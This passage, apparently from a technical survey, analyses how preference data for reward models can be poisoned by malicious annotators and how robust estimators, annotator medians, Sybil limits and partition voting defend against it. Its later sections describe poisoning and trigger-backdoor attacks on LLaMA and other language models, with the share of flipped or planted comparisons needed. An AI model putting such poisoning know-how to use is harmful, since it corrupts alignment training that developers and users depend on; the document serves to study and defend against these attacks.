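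Momentum provides the speed-up by reducing the number of steps from order L/μ to order √(L/μ). Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, describe the saving as only a constant factor when the loss has curvature in every direction. The factor is constant in the sense that L/μ doesn't depend on the amount of data.

### Filtering the features first

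A simpler approach is to filter the features before fitting anything. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) does this for linear regression. Classical estimators such as Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, can withstand false responses but may fail if a single point has both a false response and extreme features. They can withstand such points once a filter has made the features' covariance close to its known uncorrupted value. With Gaussian features, the filtered Huber estimator's error from corruption is of order ε√log(1/ε).

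If the covariance is unknown, the proven error bound is only √ε. Improving on that may take a lot of data, because an efficient statistical query algorithm needs roughly p² data points to do so, where p is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million points.

The argument also works for preference labels, where the log-loss limits every residual to 1. If the filter keeps the average of (u·x)² at or below 1 + λ for every unit vector u, a malicious fraction ε can have an average |u·x| of at most about √(λ/ε), because the honest comparisons account for nearly all of the 1. The malicious fraction can therefore shift the gradient by at most about √(ελ). With sub-Gaussian features, λ can be of order ε log(1/ε), so the error is of order ε√log(1/ε). Maximum likelihood achieves the same rate when the attacker can only flip labels.

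Filtering would defeat the earlier attack on 4,096 features, in which planted comparisons making up 0.65% of the data reversed a weight of 1. Each planted vector's whole length of 64 lay along one feature, which would raise that feature's average squared value from 1 to 27.6. If the filter capped this average at 1.15, an attacker planting comparisons along that feature would have to plant about 25% of the data to reverse the weight, but could do so by flipping only 10% of the labels.

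Such a strict limit requires a large sample, because with d features and n comparisons, chance alone can raise the largest variance in honest data to about (1 + √(d/n))². With 4,096 features, keeping this below 1.15 requires more than about 780,000 comparisons.

*Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) leaves open whether any estimator can improve on √ε error for models like logistic regression under mixture contamination, and mentions no known lower bound. For preference data, the argument with two indistinguishable rewards gives a lower bound on the error of about 2.5ε when features are standard Gaussian and weights are near zero. Filtering the features first achieves an error within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

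### Why flipped labels get through

Flipping a label does not change the difference feature x, so a filter on features removes the same comparisons whether or not anyone has flipped labels.

A filter on gradients does no better. At θ = 0, a comparison's gradient is x/2 or −x/2, depending on the label. Flipping the label reverses the gradient's sign but doesn't change its square. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so flips that push the average away from zero reduce the variance.

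In the earlier attack on standard Gaussian features, flipping 5% of the labels moved the fitted weight in direction u from 0 to 0.43. At the fitted weights, the gradients have a variance of about 0.18 along u and 0.24 in every perpendicular direction. A filter that searches for the direction of greatest variance would therefore select one perpendicular to u, the direction of the attack.

Sever's practical version removes the highest-scoring points even if the variance is normal. In the running example, after an attacker flips 10% of the labels, labels favoring the worse response have gradients of size 0.63, and the rest have gradients of size 0.37. Sever therefore drops the same labels as trimming the least likely ones does, and it exaggerates honest gaps just as much.

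The table compares the proven error rates for well-covered, sub-Gaussian features with a known covariance.

| What the attacker controls | Maximum likelihood | Sever | Feature filter, then maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ε√log(1/ε) | √ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Labels and responses, with difference features no longer than √d | ε√d, while this is small | √ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Labels and responses, with no limit on length | One comparison can reverse a preference | √ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

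Neither defence improves on maximum likelihood's rate in the first row. The same is true if the features have only bounded variance, because all three rates are then √ε. In the second row, Sever's rate is better than maximum likelihood's when ε exceeds 1/d, which is 0.024% for 4,096 features. Filtering the features gives a better rate than either.

Even an attacker who writes responses can defeat the filter by imitating honest comparisons. In the earlier medical-dosage example, adding 924 malicious comparisons to the 2,000 honest ones produced a tie. They raise the variance along the dosage feature by 45%, which would be enough to trigger a filter. But the honest and malicious dosage comparisons have identical features, so they receive identical scores. The filter therefore removes about two honest comparisons for every malicious one, and the tie remains.

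## What changes when the malicious labels come from a few annotators?

Features can't separate an honest comparison from a malicious one that copies it, but a record of who gave each label sometimes can. In the running example, any honest annotator may prefer the worse response once, but one who sees 20 such comparisons will almost never prefer it in all 20.

Suppose each annotator gives 20 labels, and 10% of the annotators are malicious and always choose the worse response. If the defender pools all the labels, the share favouring the better response is 0.9 × 0.731 = 0.658, and the fitted gap is 0.65. The defender can instead compute each annotator's share and take the median. Honest shares centre on 0.731 with a standard deviation of √(0.731 × 0.269/20) = 0.099. The malicious shares are all 0 and fill the bottom tenth of the list, so the overall median is the 44th percentile of the honest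 shares. This median is 0.717, which gives a fitted gap of about 0.93.

This calculation treats the shares as continuous. With exactly 20 labels, they come in steps of 0.05, so the median is 14/20 and the gap is 0.85. Without an attack, the median would be 15/20 and the gap would be 1.10.

No other voting pattern would lower the median further, because the median depends only on how many shares lie on each side of it. More labels per person help because they make the honest shares cluster more tightly, which brings the 44th percentile closer to the centre. The next table shows this effect, again treating shares as continuous. Its last two columns give the malicious fraction of annotators at which no method can identify the better response.

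| Labels per annotator | Fitted gap, 10% malicious, true gap 1 | Limit for a gap of 1 | Limit for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 (pooled) | 31.6% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 49% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 50% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 50% | 47% |

These limits follow from the earlier argument about two indistinguishable rewards. For reward gaps of 1 and −1, the total variation distance is 0.462 for a single label and about 0.98 for 20 labels from one person. As the number of labels per person grows, the distance approaches 1 and the limit approaches one half.

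### Learning from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study a general version of this setting. Each annotator supplies a batch of k labels, and a fraction ε of the batches may contain anything, even labels chosen after seeing the honest ones. Honest annotators may differ slightly, as long as each one's probabilities are within η of a common target.

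"Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches" proves that a method can estimate the target distribution with an error of order η + ε/√k when ε is below 1/900. Here ε is the fraction of malicious annotators, k is the number of labels in each annotator's batch, and η is the most that an honest annotator's distribution can differ from the target. No method can improve on this order, even with an unlimited number of annotators. The √k appears because evidence accumulates within a batch. If two coins differ by a small α in their chance of heads, single tosses differ by α in total variation, but sequences of k tosses differ by about α√k. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the batches can hide a difference of about ε between the distributions of whole batches, and so can only confuse coins that differ by at most about ε/√k.

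Collecting more labels from each annotator doesn't reduce η. If honest annotators' probabilities can all differ from the target by 0.05 in the same direction, the estimate can be wrong by 0.05 however many labels each person provides. In the running example, that is an error of about 0.25 in the gap.

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes, which is a problem when there are many outcomes but not for a single pair of responses. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a polynomial-time method. Its theorem covers malicious fractions up to 40%, with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k) when η is zero. The method compares each annotator's share with the median share. Annotators within the range of honest noise score zero, and the others score their squared distance from the median. Like the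 earlier filter for means, it then deletes annotators at random according to their scores until the total score is low. Each deletion removes a malicious annotator with probability at least 95%.

The constants in the proof are very conservative. In the running example with 10% malicious annotators, the deletion rule as analysed would remove no annotators until each had given nearly 200 labels. In simulations, though, the method was almost as accurate as one given the list of malicious batches, with malicious fractions as high as 49%.

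These results concern the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes. A reward with 4,096 weights is harder to estimate, because 20 labels from one person give very little information about most of the weights. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes a similar problem in crowdsourcing, where each honest user supplies too little data to learn a good model from that user alone.

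### Rank Centrality and its failure

When annotators compare many items, a defender has to check their votes on many pairs at once. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, does this for the Rank Centrality algorithm.

*Rank Centrality* (2012) scores items by a random walk. From item i, the walk moves to an opponent j with probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that j won, and otherwise stays where it is. An item's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there in the long run. Suppose the shares follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with weights wᵢ = e^(rᵢ). If the walk spends time in proportion to these weights, it moves from i to j at a rate proportional to

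wᵢ · wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ),

which is also the rate from j to i. The flows balance, so the scores equal the weights up to a common factor. With two items and a 73.1% share, the walk spends 2.72 times as long on the better one, and log 2.72 = 1 is the true gap.

Datar and colleagues assume that malicious voters know the true weights, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate. Rank Centrality fails even if every malicious voter simply chooses the item with the lower weight each time. Its relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true weight vector. For any constant fraction of malicious voters, some set of weights keeps this error above a positive constant as the number of items grows, whereas it would go to zero if all voters were honest.

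In the example from *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, half the items have a low weight and the other half have a weight b times as high. For b = 2.72 and 10% malicious voters, the paper's lower bound on the error is only about 0.03%. The gap between the two halves actually shrinks from 1 to 0.65, just as it did for pooled labels, which is a relative error of about 13%.

### Removing suspicious voters

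Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes voters before running the random walk. It treats one item at a time:

1. Pick v voters at random and ask each to compare the item with all d of its opponents.
2. Give each opponent a plus or minus sign. For each voter, add up the votes for the item (+1) and against it (−1), multiplied by these signs.
3. Flag voters whose totals lie far from the median total, where "far" means a few multiples of √(d log v).
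4. If there are more flagged voters than chance would explain, remove them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 2^d patterns of signs, and keep the remaining votes.

Testing totals with different patterns of signs can detect coordinated attacks that leave an item's overall record unchanged. Suppose malicious voters favour an item against five strong opponents and oppose it against five weak ones. Their totals look ordinary when all the signs are plus, but extreme when the signs are plus for one group of opponents and minus for the other. Honest totals vary by only about √d, while a coordinated group could shift its totals by as much as d. Rank Centrality's error depends on the sum of the absolute errors in an item's shares, which equals the signed sum of those errors for some pattern of signs. Voters who pass the test for every pattern therefore can't distort the result much, whether or not they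 are honest.

Checking all 2^d patterns for an item with d opponents is infeasible when d is 100. A faster version splits the opponents into groups of about log₂ n, where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, each group has about ten opponents, which leaves about 1,000 patterns to check per group. The total running time grows as n².

The guarantee holds whenever the malicious share of voters stays below one half by some fixed margin s. It requires a random comparison graph in which each item has of order log n opponents, and at least of order (log n)/s² voters per pair. The faster version's relative error is then at most

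480 · b^(5/2) · max( log n / v, √(log log n / log n) )

with high probability, where b is again the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. This bound goes to zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 items it exceeds 250 even when b is close to 1, while an algorithm that gives every item the same weight always has a relative error below 1. Datar and colleagues also calculate that their theoretical threshold couldn't flag anybody until n reached about 10²¹, so their experiments use stricter ones.

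With those thresholds, the method had about half the error of Rank Centrality at every fraction of malicious voters tested in simulations with 200 items and 100 voters per pair. When 30% of voters always chose the lower-weight item, Rank Centrality's order had almost no correlation with the true one. The most damaging strategy against the new method was for all malicious voters to follow one random order. The method also usually did better than Rank Centrality on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but the order improved less because several kinds had similar weights.

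The procedure needs a record of who voted, and each voter has to compare the same item with many others. Most preference datasets lack both, so Datar and colleagues used complete sushi rankings.

### Why nothing works from one half up

Suppose half of the voters are malicious. In one case, honest voters follow weights w, and malicious voters vote as honest voters would if the weights were w′. In the other case, honest voters follow w′, and malicious voters vote as honest voters would if the weights were w. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so if w and w′ are far apart, no algorithm can estimate the true weights closely with probability above one half in both. If more than half of the voters are malicious, the extra ones can vote honestly, and the argument still applies.

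The limit of one half is much better than the cut-majority condition for corrupted pairs would suggest, since every pair here can contain malicious votes. It holds for reward gaps of any size, although each voter must give many more labels when the gaps are small.

The limit disappears if malicious voters have to follow a known rule. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) assumes that a fraction h of the votes comes from honest voters and the rest from voters who invert the honest probabilities. A developer who knows h can apply the earlier correction for random flips, with 1 − h as the flip rate. The number of votes needed grows as 1/(2h − 1)², and only h = 1/2 makes the task impossible. If 80% of the votes are inverted, the developer can reverse every vote and proceed as if 20% were inverted. If the developer knows only that h is above one half, the number of votes proven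 to be enough grows as 1/(2h − 1)⁴, and the paper leaves open whether a better method exists.

Real attackers can always choose the worse response instead of inverting honest probabilities. If 10% of voters in the running example do this, correcting for a 10% rate gives a gap of only 0.84.

### Capping each person's effect

A method that tolerates malicious minorities can still fail on items that few people have judged. If only one person has scored an item, for example, the median is that person's score. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) therefore require a different guarantee. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L. F malicious voters can then move a score by at most F·L, even if no honest person has judged the item. Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L.

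Their regularised median does. It chooses the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is voter i's score. Each voter pulls z with a force of at most 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L, so one voter can move z by at most L.

The price is that honest voters also have limited influence. With L = 0.1, ten honest people who all give an item a score of 3 produce a result of only 1. It takes 30 of them to reach 3. Allouah and colleagues build a complete voting method, Mehestan, that also corrects for people who use different scales. If everyone agrees on the underlying scores and any two voters share enough items to compare their scales, it recovers those scores, up to a common shift and scale, once each item has more than

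(8/L) · (largest difference between scores / smallest non-zero difference)²

voters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, this comes to 1,280 voters per item. Whether another method could manage with fewer is an open question. They also conjecture that no rule with such a cap can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses a version of this method. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which first fits a Bradley-Terry-style model to each user's comparisons and then combines the users' scores with a capped quantile. It has run since September 2023, and by the time of the report over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. In the combining step, with Tournesol's setting of L = 0.1, one fully trusted user can move an otherwise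 unrated video's score from 0 to at most 10, on a scale from −100 to 100.

### Leaving labellers nothing to gain

Some annotators may lie to get a language model that suits them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each of M labellers has their own linear reward function. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by labelling according to a false reward, whatever the others do. The paper evaluates methods by social welfare, the average of the labellers' true rewards under the resulting policy.

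Existing methods are not strategyproof, and one strategic labeller can do great harm. In one example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This exaggeration gives the labeller so much influence that social welfare falls almost to zero.

In the worst case, a strictly strategyproof method also achieves at most 1/M of the best possible social welfare, however much data it has. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one labeller gives low welfare when all the others want something else, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless.

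Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. Their method fits a separate reward to each labeller by maximum likelihood and computes a confidence region around each estimate. It then takes the median of each reward weight across labellers and picks the policy that does best under the worst medians consistent with those regions. A labeller who provides k labels can gain at most on the order of √(d/k) by lying, where d is the number of features, multiplied by a factor that grows when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. This bound assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently within its range, which would not hold for features that trade off against each other, such as brevity and completeness.

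If everyone is truthful, the loss in social welfare is at most of order

√(d/M) + M√(d/k),

ignoring logarithms and again assuming good coverage. The first term arises because the median labeller can differ from the average one. With ten features and 100 labellers it is 0.32, and bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take ten million labels from each person. The factor M remains in the bound even if all labellers want the same thing. It may come from the proof, since the known lower limit of order √(d/k) doesn't contain it.

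The definition covers only labellers who choose a false reward and then label consistently with it, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who picks individual labels to flip or who wants to damage the model whatever the result.

### Fake accounts

Per-annotator limits protect a dataset only if one person can't pose as many annotators. Suppose 900 honest annotators give 20 labels each in the running example, and an attacker opens 890 accounts that give one malicious label each. The attacker supplies only 4.7% of the labels, and pooling all the labels would still give a gap of 0.83, but the median of the accounts' shares favours the worse response. If every account had to give 20 labels, the attacker would need 20 times as many labels for this attack.

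The danger is greatest when the public supplies the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot. Its developers applied no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, to keep training simple and avoid introducing biases. They used this reward model alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

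Tournesol gives full trust to users whose email addresses come from organisations that don't hand out accounts freely, and these users can vouch for others. Each vouch passes on only part of a user's trust, and no account can have more than 1 unit. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole system, however many fake accounts they support. Accounts without trust can still vote, but their combined weight on each video is at most 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. For example, if 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, a million fake accounts without trust have at most the weight of five fully trusted users.

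In simulations with a strict cap, Tournesol's scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were malicious. This is consistent with the limit of one half, because trust gives the system outside information about who is honest. The simulations assumed that every user trusted from the start was honest, so they don't show what happens when an attacker obtains one of those accounts. When most users were honest, a looser cap gave more accurate scores.

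### Different prompts and selective lies

Annotators usually label different prompts, so it is hard to compare how often they choose the better response. An honest annotator will choose it 95% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3, but only 52% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.1. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents a method that can combine very different raters who judge different items, but it assumes that every rater is more likely than not to order each pair correctly, which is not true of a malicious rater.

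An attacker can also label most prompts honestly. If 5,000 annotators each label 20 of the earlier example's 100,000 comparisons, 2,000 of which concern medical dosages, each annotator sees 0.4 dosage comparisons on average. Someone who lies only about dosages has an almost perfect record, and one or two false labels aren't enough to expose them, so the table's first row applies again.

The number of malicious annotators an attacker needs still depends on how the developer assigns comparisons. If annotators can choose their prompts, an attacker needs only 924 added labels to produce a tie on dosages. If the developer assigns prompts at random, malicious annotators receive a proportional share of the dosage comparisons and must make up 31.6% of all annotators to produce the same tie. Giving all 2,000 comparisons to 100 randomly chosen people, 20 each, would raise the limit to about 49% of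 that group. But an attacker who learned who they were would need to bribe only about 49 people, instead of hundreds.

Developers who remove suspicious annotators also risk discarding honest disagreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ widely on questions such as whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers, and often don't fully explain their choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harmfulness judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out in advance.

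## How many bad labels do neural reward models withstand?

Most of the theorems so far assume fixed features, but a neural reward model learns its features from the same labels that an attacker may have changed. The evidence on how many bad labels it can withstand therefore comes mainly from experiments. In two of them, changing 0.3% to 0.5% of the comparisons made a model misjudge one targeted response, or most prompts containing a chosen trigger, while barely changing its average accuracy.

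### Where the linear argument fails

The earlier bound on flipped labels divided the largest shift they can cause in the gradient by the curvature of the loss. Let g be the reward gap that a network with weights w gives to a comparison with label y. For the log-loss,

gradient = (σ(g) − y) ∇g

curvature = σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) ∇g∇gᵀ + (σ(g) − y) ∇²g,

where ∇g and ∇²g are the first and second derivatives of the gap with respect to w. In a linear model, ∇g is the fixed difference feature x and ∇²g is zero. In a network, both depend on the current weights. Changing a label from 1 to 0 then adds not only ∇g to the gradient but also ∇²g to the curvature, which can make the curvature negative in some directions.

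The curvature can also vanish. Its first term adds curvature in only one direction per comparison, so with seven billion weights and 30,000 comparisons, it adds none in nearly every direction. The factor σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.001 once the network gives a label a probability of 99.9%. The earlier bound divides by the curvature, so it no longer limits the damage when the curvature is close to zero. Yang and colleagues say that extending their guarantees to networks would require controlling the flips' effects throughout training and finding a replacement for the missing curvature.

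Memorisation can also make a neural reward model vulnerable to a small number of bad labels. In the running example, all 1,000 comparisons have identical difference features, so a linear model gives them the same prediction, a compromise between 731 labels and 269. A network that takes the text as input can distinguish the comparisons, and with enough training it can fit every label, including the false ones. Its prediction for a new comparison then depends on which training examples it treats as similar. Suppose it follows the majority among the 20 most similar ones, where about 15 honest labels favour the better response. Flipping five of those labels produces a tie, regardless of the dataset's size.

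### What survives when the features are frozen

If a developer freezes the language model and fits only the last layer, the loss is convex again and each flipped label has a fixed effect. The linear results then apply, provided that the frozen features cover the relevant differences well, honest preferences are close to linear in those features, and the features come from data the attacker has not touched.

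An experiment with Amazon product reviews suggests that a simpler model on frozen features can better withstand bad labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned review ratings into comparisons and represented each review by features from BERT, an older language model. They fitted a linear reward model and a three-layer network to these features. The network reached 100% accuracy on training data and 92.3% on test data, while the linear model reached 92.3% on training data and 91.5% on test data. To succeed completely at moving one chosen review to the top, an attacker had to flip 5% of the labels against the network and 10% against the linear model.

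Freezing the language model is therefore not enough if a flexible network sits on top of it. Yang and colleagues' guarantees did not cover their experiment with eight hidden units, which also used frozen features.

### Flipped labels and triggers in language models

Wu and colleagues got their most striking result with a LLaMA-7B reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. The attacker tried to promote the response that a clean model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made the reward model rank this response above all the others in the evaluation. Flipping the same share also pushed the highest-scoring response to the bottom when that was the goal. Test accuracy fell very little in either case. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

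In other tasks, attackers had to flip more labels, so a single percentage for all neural reward models would hide how much the results vary. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, flipping 10% of the labels promoted the worst behaviour about 90% of the time, compared with just over 50% in two other robot tasks. In Atari games, flipping 5% succeeded nearly 50% of the time.

The defences tested resemble the methods in earlier sections. One looked for unusual directions in the features, another dropped the comparisons with the highest loss, and a third, ALIBI, randomised the labels and corrected for the added noise. None had much effect on the LLaMA attack. ALIBI did better on the Amazon data, where it reduced the attack's success rate with 10% of labels flipped from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

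In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped labels to make a LLaMA-7B reward model favour longer answers, which take more compute to generate. The share of test pairs in which it scored the longer response higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, compared with 46.1% under random flips, while its accuracy at identifying the safer response fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. In a later version, *RLHFPoison* (2023), they acknowledge that the attacker could see the entire preference dataset, which a typical annotator could not.

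Triggers give the attacker more power than label flips alone. A trigger is a word or phrase that honest prompts rarely or never contain. An attacker adds it to some training prompts so that the model learns to behave differently whenever it appears. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained LLaMA-2 reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They added a trigger to a share of the prompts and flipped the labels on those comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the safer response.

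| Share of comparisons changed | 7B, no trigger in test prompt | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger in test prompt | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The 0.5% in the table is 212 comparisons. Reversing every judgement of the clean 7B model would give an accuracy of 26.7%, so with 10% of comparisons poisoned, the trigger reverses the model's judgements almost completely. Accuracy without the trigger does not change. At 0.5%, choosing only the most harmful conversations did not make the attack more effective, as accuracy with the trigger was 49.1% instead of 42.5%.

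The language model underneath these reward models had already been trained on poisoned conversations in an earlier stage. Rando and Tramèr say the attack also works without this, but a frozen layer may already be poisoned.

### Newer models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. They added a trigger to 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and rewrote the preferred responses in those comparisons to mention a chosen company or political subject. The trigger raised the share of responses mentioning the chosen company or subject by an average of 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models mentioned it about as often as models trained on the unaltered data.

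Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average effect was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used the same type of attack on three of these models, but poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The effect was not always larger than in the earlier study. For OLMo-1B, the effect for Tesla went from 1 point at 3% poisoning to 34 points at 10%, but the effect for immigration went from 36 points to 9. The two studies trained and sampled their models differently, and such details evidently matter as much as the poisoned share.

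All these budgets are upper limits on what an attacker needs, because a better choice of comparisons might achieve the same result with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* gives a method that takes a malicious set of labels and searches for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. Large models also remain mostly untested. The largest reward model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the larger models in *PoisonBench* were tested with changed text as well as changed preferences.

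### Why average accuracy misses the damage

An attacker has to corrupt the model's predictions on most kinds of comparison to reduce its average accuracy to chance. But if the network is flexible enough to treat one topic separately, an attacker targeting that topic has to outweigh only the honest labels relevant to it, as in the earlier medical-dosage example.

An attack can ruin a reward model's accuracy on one topic without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Suppose a topic makes up 2% of the test pairs, and an attack cuts accuracy on it from 74% to 26%. Average accuracy falls by 0.02 × 48 = 0.96 points. With 2,200 test pairs, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the standard error of the average is 0.94 points, so the drop is hard to distinguish from chance.

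Wang and colleagues tested a less extreme case by flipping labels only on questions beginning with "How". On those questions, the reward model's preference for the longer response rose from 32.9% to 64.8% of pairs, and its safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2%. On all other questions, safety accuracy was 70.1%, slightly higher than before. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker added comparisons about a chosen entity, and accuracy on clean comparisons also stayed about the same.

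Repetition in a dataset can further reduce the number of label flips needed to attack a topic. Wu and colleagues attribute the 0.3% result to the small number of distinct prompts and responses in their safety data. Many responses were nearly identical to the target, so a few dozen flips were enough to change how the model scored all of them.

A single annotator who received the right comparisons could supply that many labels. Wu and colleagues note that the full dataset of about 330,000 question–answer pairs came from 70 annotators, so each supplied 1.4% of the pairs on average, nearly five times the share used in the attack.

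### Does the share or the number matter?

If 212 bad comparisons can reverse a reward model trained on 42,500, it matters whether reversing one trained on ten times as many would take 2,120 or still only 212.

The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They planted documents in the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. Planting 250 documents worked at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

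The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

The design of the fine-tuning experiment helps explain why. Most of the clean data was harmless instructions. The examples most relevant to the attack were refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. More clean data therefore added almost nothing that contradicted the attack.

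In the linear analysis, whether an attacker needs more labels as the dataset grows depends on what the new comparisons are about. In the medical-dosage example, with 100,000 honest comparisons, an attacker had to add 924 labels to produce a tie. If the dataset grows to a million comparisons and dosages remain 2% of them, the attacker needs about 9,240. If all the new comparisons concern other topics, 924 are still enough. A trigger is an extreme case of a topic that the new comparisons don't cover, because honest data contain no examples of it, however large the dataset.

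An attacker who can only flip labels cannot introduce a trigger, so the number of flips needed stays constant only if the number of honest comparisons on the topic also stays constant. Souly and colleagues did not test preference labels or reward models, so their result does not show that 250 flips would corrupt any reward model. They also did not test whether the trigger would still produce gibberish after later safety training, and they suggest that more complex behaviour might need more examples.

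Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion, that their reinforcement learning results suggest the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. The attack was less effective when the policy trained for two passes over data with 3% poisoning than for one pass with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model used in the 3% run had also learned from less poison. Settling the question for preference labels would require separately varying the number of false labels and the number of honest labels on the same topic.

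### Guarantees from models trained on separate parts

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives guarantees for neural networks without any assumption about features or curvature. It splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose a developer divides 100,000 comparisons into 500 parts of 200 and trains a model on each, and 380 models prefer response A while 120 prefer B. One flipped label can change at most one model's vote, which would cut A's lead of 260 by two, so A is certain to win after any 129 flips. Even if all 500 models agree, 250 flips could produce a tie, so the guarantee covers at most 249 flips, or just under 0.25% of the labels.

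The rule that assigns comparisons to parts must not depend on the labels. Otherwise, flipping one label could move a comparison from one part to another and change two votes. This mistake is easy to make because preference datasets often store the preferred response first. A developer who assigns comparisons by their text can avoid it by putting the two responses in alphabetical order beforehand.

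More parts allow a larger guarantee, but each model then has less data. If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from the unlabelled data, which limits the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled images, Levine and Feizi obtained these results with shared features:

| Parts | Flips withstood by the median test image | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model |
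|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

When the attacker could also add or remove images, the models could not share features in this way. Accuracy with 250 parts was then only 55.7%, and the median guarantee covered five changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens such guarantees by using each example to train several models.

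The guarantees are very cautious because they assume that one flipped label can change a model's vote. In the running example, a part with 200 labels has about 146 for the better response, so an attacker typically needs 46 flips to produce a tie in it. Producing ties in the easiest 250 of the 500 parts takes about 10,300 flips, or 10% of the dataset, while the standard certificate covers 249 flips. A single model fitted to all the labels would withstand more flips here, 23.1% of the dataset, because voting lets the attacker ignore half of the parts.

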